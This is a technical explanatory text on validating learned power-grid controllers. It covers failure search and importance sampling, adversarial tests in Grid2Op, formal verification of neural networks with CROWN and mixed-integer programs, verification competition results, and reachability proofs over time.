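Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. The tester chooses disturbances to maximize a score, which is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, minus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring run is the most likely failure.

In the town, the game has four moves. The first three set whether each line is in service, and the fourth sets the level of demand. The tester can play this game with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the moves tried so far. In each round, the program follows the branches that have scored best, with some allowance for rarely tried ones, until it reaches a new move. It adds that move to the tree, chooses the remaining moves at random, runs the simulation and uses the result to update the score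 of every move on the path. In a longer test, each level of the tree would be a five-minute step. Corso and colleagues also describe versions that use reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which chooses disturbances that make the controller fail.

A line outage scores ln 0.0037, or −5.6. Demand of 200 megawatts scores 4.9 less than average demand. One outage with demand just above 200 therefore scores about −10.5, while two outages with average demand score −11.2. The search should settle on the single outage with high demand, because that particular evening is about twice as likely as the one with two outages.

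The double-outage failure is nevertheless four times as probable overall. It happens at almost any level of demand, and its probability is spread over many evenings that are each fairly unlikely. The single most likely failure scenario is a good place to start repairs, but most of the risk may lie elsewhere.

### Estimating the probability of failure

Neither search gives a failure rate. The direct way to estimate one is to draw n evenings from their natural distribution, run the controller on each and divide the number of failures by n. If the true probability is P, the standard error as a fraction of P is

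√((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP).

An error of 10% requires nP = 100, which means observing about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million runs, or 116 days of computing at one second per run.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous evenings more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the natural probability of an evening x, and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate from N runs is

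(1/N) × Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws an evening a thousand times too often, each failure on that evening counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every run would then have the weight P, and a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would need to know P and every failure in advance to construct it, so practical methods approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method would work as follows in the town:

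1. Draw 1,000 evenings from the natural distribution and run the controller on each. About 11 of them will have a line out.
2. Keep the worst 1% by score. Nearly all of these will be evenings with one line out.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to the evenings kept, giving each the weight p(x)/q(x). Outages are now common.
4. Draw another 1,000 evenings from the new distribution and keep the worst again, which now means those with high demand as well as an outage.
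5. Repeat until the evenings kept are real failures, then use the last distribution as q in the estimate.

Suppose the tester ends up with a sampling distribution that takes out one line at random, keeps the other two in service and centres demand on 200 megawatts with the same spread as before. Half of the runs now fail. About 350 runs are enough to estimate the probability of the single-outage failure with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 10 million under plain sampling.

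In multilevel splitting, the tester keeps the worst tenth of the runs, copies them, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats. This doesn't require choosing a formula for q. If it takes five rounds to reach failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. According to Corso and colleagues, multilevel splitting handles large numbers of inputs better than the cross-entropy method does.

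Recent methods need far fewer runs than plain sampling. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried cases and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method draws new cases mainly where this model predicts failure, then uses the same results to update both the model and the sampling distribution. On a model of a steel shaft under bending and twisting, it accurately estimated a failure probability of 4.7 in a million with fewer than 100 runs. Plain sampling would need about 21 million runs for a 10% error.

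The shaft has five continuous inputs. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that the method scales poorly to many inputs and doesn't natively handle discrete ones. That is a serious limitation for grids, which may have hundreds of lines, each either in service or out.

### When the search misses a failure

The tester in the cross-entropy example can underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about five. The chance that the first 1,000 evenings include a double outage is only about 4%. If they don't, the tester may fit a distribution in which exactly one line is out, and no later round can draw two. After 10,000 runs from that distribution, the tester would typically report a failure probability of 0.0000098, with a standard error of 0.0000002. The true value is about 0.00005.

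The standard error does not reflect the problem, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary if the tester drew another 10,000 evenings from the same distribution. Corso and colleagues recommend looking for very large weights, which suggest that the tester is rarely drawing important cases, but here every weight is small because the cases that would have had large ones never appear. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* that resampling cannot recover scenarios that a method never selected.

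The formula chosen for q can determine whether this happens. If the tester had taken each line out independently with probability one-third, about a quarter of the runs would have had two or more lines out, and the double-outage failure would have been obvious. That choice is easy to think of for a town with three lines, but on the 118-bus competition grid, a controller might mishandle only a few of the many thousands of pairs of lines.

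### Guarding against missed failures

The usual precaution is to sample from a mixture, drawing some of the runs from the natural distribution so that every possible evening has some chance of appearing. If the tester draws 1,000 of the 10,000 runs this way, there is still only a 4% chance that they include a double outage, so the estimate will usually be five times too low, as before. If a double outage does appear, it has a weight of 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is then about 20 times too high. The estimate would be correct when averaged over many such tests, even though any single test would be badly wrong.

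Renganathan and Booth also mix in the natural distribution, and on one test function their method did much better than this arithmetic suggests. The function has two inputs and four separate failure regions. The five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 evaluations. The regions together cover only 0.2% of the square, so natural draws alone would rarely have landed in them. The smooth statistical model must have guided much of the search by predicting from nearby results where the function was likely to be high. But a controller's response to losing lines 12 and 47 together may have little to do with its response to losing either alone. Renganathan and Booth's proof that the method finds every failure region holds only as the number of runs goes to infinity.

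A certificate makes the remaining uncertainty explicit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a mixture to limit the largest possible weight. If natural draws make up a share s of the runs, no weight can exceed W = 1/s. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

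Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the tester hasn't seen.

In the town, with 10,000 runs, a 10% natural share and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.0086. It is valid for the controller, but it is 170 times the true probability. Reducing the bound's last term alone to 0.00005 would take about 1.7 million runs, nearly as many as the 2 million that plain sampling needs to estimate the probability to within 10%. Only the natural draws protect against a failure that nobody suspects, and the zero-failure bound applies to them as it does to an operating record.

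The certificate is more useful when failures are common. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that violated its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. Their learned sampling region missed some failures, but the bound still held because 85% of the draws came from the natural distribution. A failure rate of 1.37% is far higher than a grid operator would accept for blackouts.

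Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible conditions. Dispersion is the radius of the largest untested gap. Star discrepancy compares the share of tests in each region with that region's share of the volume. Neither needs a probability model, but relying on them means assuming that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes and that no dangerous region is smaller than the gaps. Corso and colleagues report that, with many inputs, dispersion is hard to compute and can be overly conservative. A grid with 20 lines, each either in or out of service, has about a million possible combinations of line states, even before demand is varied.

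An engineer who can list the failures in advance can do much better. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) gives a method that picks one listed event at random, draws a case in which it happens, and corrects for overlap between events. The paper proves that with J events and n runs, the relative standard error is at most √((J + 1/J − 2)/(4n)). In a power grid problem with 5,772 constraints and a failure probability below 10⁻²², 10,000 runs gave a relative error of about 0.24%. In the town, the tester would list "one line out and demand above 200" and "two or more lines out", and 10,000 runs would give a relative error of at most 0.35%.

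This method cannot miss a listed event, but the list is hard to write for a learned controller. In the grid problem, failures were excessive differences in voltage phase between connected points, and engineers could list these from the physics. A learned controller introduces new failures, and nobody knows where they are until a search finds them.

### Failure searches on simulated grids

Grid researchers have so far focused more on finding weaknesses in learned controllers than on estimating how often the controllers fail. The clearest example of an adversarial search is in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025). Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos tested a controller that relieves overloaded lines on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps. They altered the measurements the controller received, as a broken sensor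 or an intruder might, but didn't change the grid itself.

The study compared three sources of error. The first set values to zero or multiplied them by random factors, with each error lasting half an hour on average. The second shifted every measurement by up to 10%, in the direction that made the controller's best action look least attractive. The third was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere. Random errors and the calculated 10% shifts mostly left the controller with over 90% of its normal reward and survival time, except when a new random error appeared at every step. The trained attacker reduced reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30% of normal.

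A random test alone would have made this controller look robust. The trained attacker changed 53 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the heaviest random errors, so the number of changes probably doesn't explain all of the damage, and the timing of the attacks seems to matter too. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained attacker could also replace several chosen measurements at once with zeros or very large numbers. The experiment also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't include an estimate of how often such attacks would happen.

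Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested exhaustively instead. Their grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, so they could start a simulation from each of the 21,699 combinations of one to five lost lines. They raised demand by 25% and added an opponent that disconnected the most heavily loaded lines at every step. Each run lasted up to 100 steps. The controller used one neural network in ordinary conditions and another when any line's loading passed a threshold.

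| Lines lost at the start | Average steps survived with the controller | Average steps survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The controller clearly helps in this simulation, but it kept the grid running slightly longer after losing five lines than after losing one. This is odd, because a grid with a quarter of its lines missing should be harder to run. Peter and Korkali describe the performance as consistent and don't explain the increase. The controller may have reconnected the lost lines, which would be impossible after a storm had brought them down. Somebody would have to check individual runs before treating these figures as evidence about real outages.

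Exhaustive testing cannot miss a combination within its limits, but it doesn't scale. The 118-bus competition grid has about 1.8 billion combinations of five lines, even before the tester varies demand.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, search larger spaces by sampling. They give each possible set of disturbances a probability proportional to its natural probability multiplied by e^J, where J measures how badly the system performs. They draw samples by a random walk that tends to move towards sets with higher values of this new probability. This produces a collection of failures that are both plausible and severe, whereas a simple search might return only one. They also adjust the design to withstand the failures found so far and then search for new ones.

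The grid experiments used networks of 14 and 57 buses, the larger with 80 lines. The disturbances were changes in how easily each line carried current, so an outage could be represented as a continuous quantity. The experiments show that the search can handle a grid of this size, but they provide little evidence about learned policies because the design under test was a fixed set of generator settings.

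The random walk can also miss failures when two failure regions are far apart with only safe conditions between them, because it may stay in one region for a very long time. Dawson and Fan reduce this risk by running many walks from different starting points and by tempering, which starts with a flatter distribution that is easier to cross and gradually sharpens it. Tempering helps if the walks find the important regions while the distribution is still flat, but the samples are not enough to confirm that they did.

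### Choosing test conditions independently of training

Even a thorough search covers only the conditions that the tester varies. If training and testing hold the same conditions fixed, the test will miss any weakness that depends on them. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be for a driving controller. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees, and its developers had reported a 90.11% success rate on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

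Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials in which they varied the weather, the pause before the manoeuvre and the thresholds at which the controller moved from one phase to the next. They also varied the lighting and the length of the recording, and as expected, neither made a difference. The car completed the turn in 18.7% of trials. They accepted only 16.9%, because they also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control.

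The trials gave every combination of conditions equal weight, however unusual, so the 16.9% does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on the road. The trials also varied the thresholds, which are part of the controller, and a developer could avoid the six of 12 threshold combinations that produced no accepted trials. No trial with the shortest pause succeeded either, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. But even the best combination of thresholds reached only 56.2%, so poor threshold settings do not account for the whole drop from 90.11%.

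The choice of pass mark also affected the results. The simulator's built-in score was based on the car's heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had finished. By that score, the best combination of thresholds had a 54.2% success rate. No trial with that combination passed the independent test, because the car stopped turning too early and reached the right heading only by coasting.

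Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked how much of this a search with fewer trials would have found. Their adaptive method tested extreme values first, then values near where the result changed from pass to fail. It used 631 trials and tested every value of every parameter, so it scored a perfect 1 on a standard coverage index. But it missed 14 of the 195 accepted trials, all in two small, isolated groups. Missing a few safe conditions does little harm, but a search like this could also miss a small group of dangerous ones.

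An independent test of a grid controller would vary settings that training in Grid2Op usually holds fixed, such as line ratings, the delay before protection acts and the rules the simulated opponent follows. Changing the opponent's rules would have exposed the line-opening trick that Krame Kadurha and colleagues reported, and the tester could have seen it in the results without knowing how the controller worked.

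## Proving worst-case bounds on a controller's outputs

In the three-line town, attempting a proof would expose the fault that a search can easily miss. The engineer specifies a range of conditions, such as every level of demand from 110 to 200 megawatts with any two lines out, and a program checks whether the controller meets its specification everywhere in that range. The proof would fail because the controller never starts the power plant when two lines are out. The engineer has to include double outages in the range, but doesn't need to suspect that the controller mishandles them or have an example of such a failure.

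Formal proof is attractive mainly because it covers every input in the stated range, including inputs that no sample would reach. A certified bound limits how severe a violation could be anywhere in that range. Running 5,000 random tests without a violation only limits the violation rate to 0.06%, and doesn't show how severe a violation could be.

### Defining the worst case

Let f be the network, X the set of inputs and F the set of safe outputs. The verifier has to show that f(x) lies in F for every x in X. Engineers often restate this as a search for the worst violation. If c(x) is a quantity such as the voltage at one bus, with limits c_min and c_max, the worst violation is

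ν = max over all x in X of max(0, c(x) − c_max, c_min − c(x)).

If ν is 0, the network satisfies the limit for every input in X. If ν is 0.02 pu, the largest violation caused by any input in X is 0.02 pu.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* that the largest violation found in a test set is a lower bound on ν, because a tested input actually causes it. A verifier supplies the upper bound.

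Most of the networks that engineers try to verify are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small example is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

This network computes the absolute value of x, so its true output range is 0 to 1. A verifier has to calculate that range from the neurons.

### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

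Early verifiers rewrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output a then has to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u × b, a ≤ z − l × (1 − b),

where b is either 0 or 1. If b is 1, the constraints force a to equal z, and the neuron is on. If b is 0, they force a to be zero, and the neuron is off. A solver then looks for the input and the on-off pattern that make the violation as large as possible. In the small network, it would find that y is largest at x = 1 or x = −1, where it equals 1.

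If the solver runs to completion, its answer is exact, and it also returns the input that causes the worst violation. However, each neuron with an undecided state doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out large groups of patterns at once, but they need tight bounds l and u. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no binary variable.

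Venzke and colleagues applied this encoding to networks that predict solutions to the DC optimal power flow problem, a linear approximation that treats voltage magnitudes as constant. On grids of up to 300 buses, the exact worst violation was up to ten times as large as the worst one in the data. The worst cases lay at the edges of the input range, and training a network on a wider range of loads than it had to be certified for systematically reduced them.

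Venzke and colleagues reduced the number of binary variables by fixing the state of any neuron that was always on, or always off, in the training and test data. But a neuron that was off in every sample might switch on for an input far from all of them, and a proof is supposed to cover such inputs. Fixing a neuron is safe only if its computed range confirms that it can't change state.

The same encoding can check cost as well as safety. The engineer adds the mathematical conditions that define the cheapest solution, and the solver searches for the load at which the network's choice exceeds the minimum cost by the most. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) evaluates checks of this kind on DC grids of 57 to 1,354 buses, using 16 processor threads and a six-hour limit per check. Wider load ranges made the problems harder to solve.

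The full AC equations are much harder because power depends on products of voltages, so the optimization problem is no longer linear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line-flow violation on a grid of only 39 buses, which the solver couldn't finish in five hours. The paper proposes relaxing the problem by replacing the exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to handle. This still gives a valid upper limit, but it may be higher than the true worst case.

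### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. In the small network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the method doesn't account for the neurons sharing an input, and no single x can bring both to 1.

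The verifier can prove the exact range of y by splitting the range of x at zero. The second neuron is off when x is between 0 and 1, and the first is off when x is between −1 and 0. In both cases, y lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the bound holds for the whole range of x.

CROWN, the method behind the strongest current verifiers, keeps track of shared inputs by carrying straight lines through the network instead of plain ranges. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the upper line is

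u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line is αz, where α is any slope from 0 to 1. In the small network, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels and the upper limit is 1, without any splitting. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible.

Even the best slopes can leave a bound loose. A network that computes ReLU(x) with two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other always outputs zero, but over the range from −1 to 1, the best pair of lines gives an upper bound of 0.5. Splitting the range at zero also solves this, since each neuron is then a straight line on each half.

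Branch-and-bound repeats the splitting automatically. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it picks a neuron, splits the problem into that neuron's "on" and "off" cases, discards any case it can prove safe and splits the rest again. It finishes when no cases remain or when it finds a real input that breaks the limit. β-CROWN does this efficiently for ReLU networks, and GenBaB extends it to curved functions such as the squares and products in the AC equations. With unlimited time, the method can prove or disprove any such property of a ReLU network. In practice, the number of cases can keep doubling until time runs out, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

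The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe it as a general tool for bounding nonlinear functions, including neural networks. An engineer can therefore attach the equations for line current to a neural network's output and use the program to bound the current itself.

### Certifying networks that replace AC optimal power flow

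The most complete grid results come from later work at the Technical University of Denmark. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to choose generator settings for test grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, using the full AC equations. For each grid they generated 55,000 sets of loads, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They used 40,000 sets for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

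The two network designs differ in how much the verifier can check. The power network takes the loads and predicts each generator's output and voltage, and a conventional solver then computes the rest of the grid's state. The solver works by repeated approximation, which bound propagation can't handle, so the verifier can only check the generator settings. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and ordinary algebra then gives the line currents and generator outputs, so the verifier can compute bounds for every operating limit. The voltage networks were also 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than solving the original problem, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power networks.

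Giraud and colleagues trained each design in two ways. Ordinary training penalised violations in the training samples. In the new method, they also ran CROWN during training and penalised its upper bound on the violation over the whole load range. This works because the CROWN bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so the training algorithm can reduce them like any other error.

The order in which the penalties were introduced mattered. For the voltage network, penalties on voltage and current began after 50 passes through the training data, and those on generator output began after 300. Power is a product of voltage and current, and the verifier encloses each product with four linear inequalities called a McCormick envelope. The envelope is tighter when the ranges of both factors are narrower, so it made sense to narrow the voltage and current ranges first. On the largest grid,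 the penalties increased the voltage network's training time from about 20 hours to 28.

After training, the team used the full α,β-CROWN to look for the worst violation. The verifier can only answer questions of the form "is the violation at most 4 everywhere?", so they ran a binary search:

1. Start with a lower end of 0 and a high upper end.
2. Ask the verifier about the midpoint.
3. If it proves the claim, move the upper end down to the midpoint.
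4. If it finds a counterexample, move the lower end up to the violation that the counterexample causes.
5. If it runs out of time, move the lower end up to the midpoint anyway.
6. Repeat until the two ends nearly meet or the total time is up, then report the upper end.

The fifth step lets the search continue after a timeout, but from then on only the upper end of the search range is a proved limit. Suppose the true worst violation is 1 and the search starts between 0 and 8. The verifier proves a bound of 4, times out on 2 and then proves 3. The search then stays between 2 and 3, so the reported bound is at least twice the true worst violation. The total time was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

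### Test results compared with certified bounds

For the 793-bus grid, the certified bounds were far above anything in the test set.

| Network and limit | Training | Worst violation in 5,000 tests (pu) | Certified bound (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power network, generator power | Ordinary | 0.00 | 38.86 |
| Power network, generator power | With bound penalties | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Voltage network, generator power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820.0 |
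| Voltage network, generator power | With bound penalties | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Voltage network, bus voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Voltage network, bus voltage | With bound penalties | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The 38.86 pu in the first row is an upper bound on the worst violation. The verifier, using relaxed equations, could not rule out a violation that large within the time limit, but it didn't find an input that causes one. The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound, so between 0 and 38.86 pu with ordinary training and between 0 and 4.11 pu with the new method.

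Some of the bounds are so large that they must mostly reflect loose calculation. If 1 pu is 100 megawatts, as is usual for these test grids, 3,820 pu is about 29 times the nominal load of the whole grid. Giraud and colleagues blame loose relaxations and short time limits. They also took the networks that had the new training and certified them on narrower and narrower load ranges, shrinking toward a single point at 80% of nominal load. Nearly all the violations shrank to almost nothing for the power networks, but large bounds remained for the voltage networks even on very small ranges, where a network's output can hardly vary. The looseness there evidently came from how the verifier handled the equations that turn voltages into power.

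Testing, by contrast, can miss the worst cases. The 793-bus grid has 503 loads, so the range of possible loads has at least 2⁵⁰³ corners, far too many to test individually. The sampled loads tended to rise and fall together and were rarely near either end of their ranges, so a test set would almost never include a case with half of the loads at 60% and the other half at 100%. Venzke and colleagues found the worst cases at the edges of the range, so a clean test result is weak evidence about how the controller behaves there.

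The new training improved what an engineer can guarantee, but it may not have made the networks safer to the same degree. The certified bound on the voltage violation fell from 53.0 to 0.35 pu, a factor of about 150, while the worst violation in the test set rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The true worst case lies between the test-set violation and the certified bound, so it may well have fallen, but we can't tell from these figures. Part of the improvement in the bound probably comes from the networks becoming easier to analyse.

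A bound of 0.35 pu is still too large for operation. If the permitted voltage is 0.9 to 1.1 pu, the actual voltage could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.45 pu under this guarantee. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may need to be reduced further before widespread use. They are less worried about generator power, because an operator can cap a setting that exceeds a generator's limit. Another generator then has to make up the difference. Operators cannot cap a voltage or a line current this way, because both depend on the state of the whole grid.

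Two results show that the method can prove a specification outright, at least on small grids and for some limits. On the 57-bus grid, the voltage network with the new training had a certified line-flow violation of zero, so none of its predicted flows exceeds a line's limit anywhere in the load range. On the 118-bus grid, the bound on the power network's generator-voltage violations was also zero.

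The remaining violations were unevenly spread. For the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator had 10.83%. The training penalty used the average over all generators, so training could reduce it by improving the many easy cases without fixing the worst one, which matters most for safety.

### Progress in the verification competitions

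Faster verifiers would tighten these bounds, and verifiers are improving quickly. Researchers compare them in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

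One set of questions concerns AC optimal power flow. The networks predict a solution from 22 to 402 inputs, then calculate how far it violates the limits on power balance, line flow, generation and voltage. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 63 of that year's 69 questions, with 58 proofs and five counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 68, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. α,β-CROWN won the contest in both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

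Branch-and-bound seems to account for much of this success. A deliberately simple entry in 2026 used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting and proved only 17 of the power flow properties. It ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference between 17 and 62 is large.

Vibecheck came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 66 of the power flow questions and 3,108 in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it there. Building a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to.

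The power flow questions are easier than the task Giraud and colleagues attempted. Each one covers only load changes around a single load profile with a known solution. Their designers also adjusted the size of the change and the permitted violation according to how easily a standard attack found a counterexample. Settling 68 of 69 such questions doesn't mean a tool could certify a useful limit over the whole range from 60% to 100%.

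The contests also show that a verifier's proof can be wrong. In 2025, one set consisted entirely of false properties with hidden counterexamples, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN.

The contest can miss false proofs when nobody knows the right answer, because it penalises them only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, an entry that samples inputs and refines the most extreme results, came second on the power flow questions in 2025 with 54 reported proofs. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest accepted these answers because no other tool contradicted them. Testing also relies on the absence of a known counterexample, a weakness that formal proof was supposed to remove.

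Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a limit on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and tightened the rules, although Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases remain. In the longer term, they aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a utility would be wise to run two independent verifiers and leave a margin between the certified bound and the real limit.

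### Conditions outside the proof

A certificate covers only inputs in the range X. The certificates of Giraud and colleagues cover loads up to 100% of nominal, so they don't apply on a cold evening when load reaches 105%. An engineer can widen the range, but wider ranges give looser bounds and require a network trained on those loads. The range also lets each load vary independently, so it includes combinations that would never occur. A verifier may spend most of its time on these combinations, and one of them may make the bound high.

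For the voltage network, the certified state may also differ from the one the grid would reach. The network predicts voltages, and the loads those voltages imply don't exactly match the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with bound penalties matched individual loads to about 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power, compared with about 90% and 82% under ordinary training. If an operator applied the predicted generator settings, the real loads would put the grid in a somewhat different state, with different line flows. The power network avoids this mismatch by using a solver, but then the verifier can't check the line flows. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified bounds on the solver's result.

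Every certificate so far also assumes a fixed topology. The equations include the properties of each line, so they change when a line goes out of service. Proving N-1 security would mean repeating the proof for every line that might be lost, and covering double outages on the 118-bus competition grid would take thousands more proofs. Errors in the grid model's line data would also carry over into each certificate. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) addresses the harder case of neural networks that model line switching, and targets the largest amount of demand that might have to be disconnected.

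Verifiers can in principle handle controllers with discrete outputs, such as those that choose which lines to switch. A standard VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The advice is whichever of five outputs is lowest, so a verifier can prove that a network never recommends a left turn in a given situation by showing that another output is always lower. The first attempts at the benchmark's 186 questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them. The previous year's rules allowed about two minutes per question. But these networks have only five inputs, while the 793-bus networks have about a thousand, and a grid controller may have tens of thousands of actions to compare.

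Finally, each certificate covers only a single decision. A network might set a generator to 100 megawatts at one step and 400 at the next. Both settings are within the generator's limits, but it can't change its output that fast. Giraud and colleagues leave these ramping limits to future work. Proofs about behaviour over time must also include the grid's response.

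## Proving that the grid stays safe under a controller

A controller can overload a line through a series of actions that are each within their limits. Suppose a town's demand is 230 megawatts and its power plant supplies 50, so three lines carry the other 180, or 60 each. At 18:00 the controller opens one line to relieve a neighbouring part of the grid. The other two then carry 90 each, below their rating of 100. At 18:05 the controller cuts the plant's output to 20 megawatts to save fuel, well within the plant's range of 0 to 120. The two lines must now carry 210 megawatts, or 105 each, which overloads both.

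Either action would have been safe on its own, so certificates that check each action against its own limits would pass both. Checking the line loadings one step ahead would catch the cut in output, but sometimes the mistake comes earlier. Suppose demand is about to jump by 60 megawatts, the plant can add only 30 in time, and the open line can't be switched back. Opening the line at 18:00 then makes the overload unavoidable, even though no line exceeds its rating yet.

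A proof of safety over time therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and the grid together. Let x_t be the state of the grid at step t, π(x_t) the controller's action and f the grid's response. Then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)),

which Li and colleagues write as a single function, g(x_t). An engineer can enclose all the states that g can reach, find a quantity that falls along every path, or find a boundary that no path crosses.

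### Reachability

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. The verifier then repeats the calculation from that enclosure. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. If one does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the grid may never reach the states in the overlap.

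Let x be the deviation of a grid's frequency from nominal in hertz, with anything beyond 0.5 in either direction unsafe. Each second, a tenth of the deviation dies away naturally, the controller adds a correction u, and changes in load push the frequency up or down by an amount w of at most 0.05:

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t + w_t.

Without the controller, a steady push in one direction would move the frequency towards the limit. Suppose the controller applies u = −0.4x, so that x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t. If the deviation starts within 0.2, it is within 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.15 after one second, 0.125 after two and 0.1125 after three.

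The first enclosure lies inside the starting range, so any state within 0.2 leads to another state within 0.2, and the proof holds for all time. Engineers call such a range forward invariant. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* that forward invariance has been extremely hard to prove for anything beyond the simplest systems. They instead prove safety over a fixed number of steps, training driving and drone controllers to be provably safe for a few steps, then gradually more. Their proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as those for earlier methods. However, the proofs are about a neural network model of the vehicle, so they apply to a real vehicle only as far as that model is accurate.

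### Why enclosures grow

In the frequency example, the enclosure shrinks because the calculation accounts for how u depends on x. A cruder verifier might compute the range of the controller's output separately. If x is within 0.2, u is within 0.08, and adding the worst cases gives a bound of 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.31. The next two enclosures extend to 0.453 and 0.639. The verifier can't prove safety beyond the second step, even though the real deviation never exceeds 0.2.

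Keeping track of the shared input, as CROWN does within a single network, solves the problem here. With several state variables, the shape of the enclosure also matters. A generator's speed and angle swing together after a disturbance, which rotates the set of possible states. If a square set turns by 45 degrees, an upright box needs sides 1.41 times as long to contain it. If each step starts from the previous step's box, the box is 32 times as wide after ten such turns.

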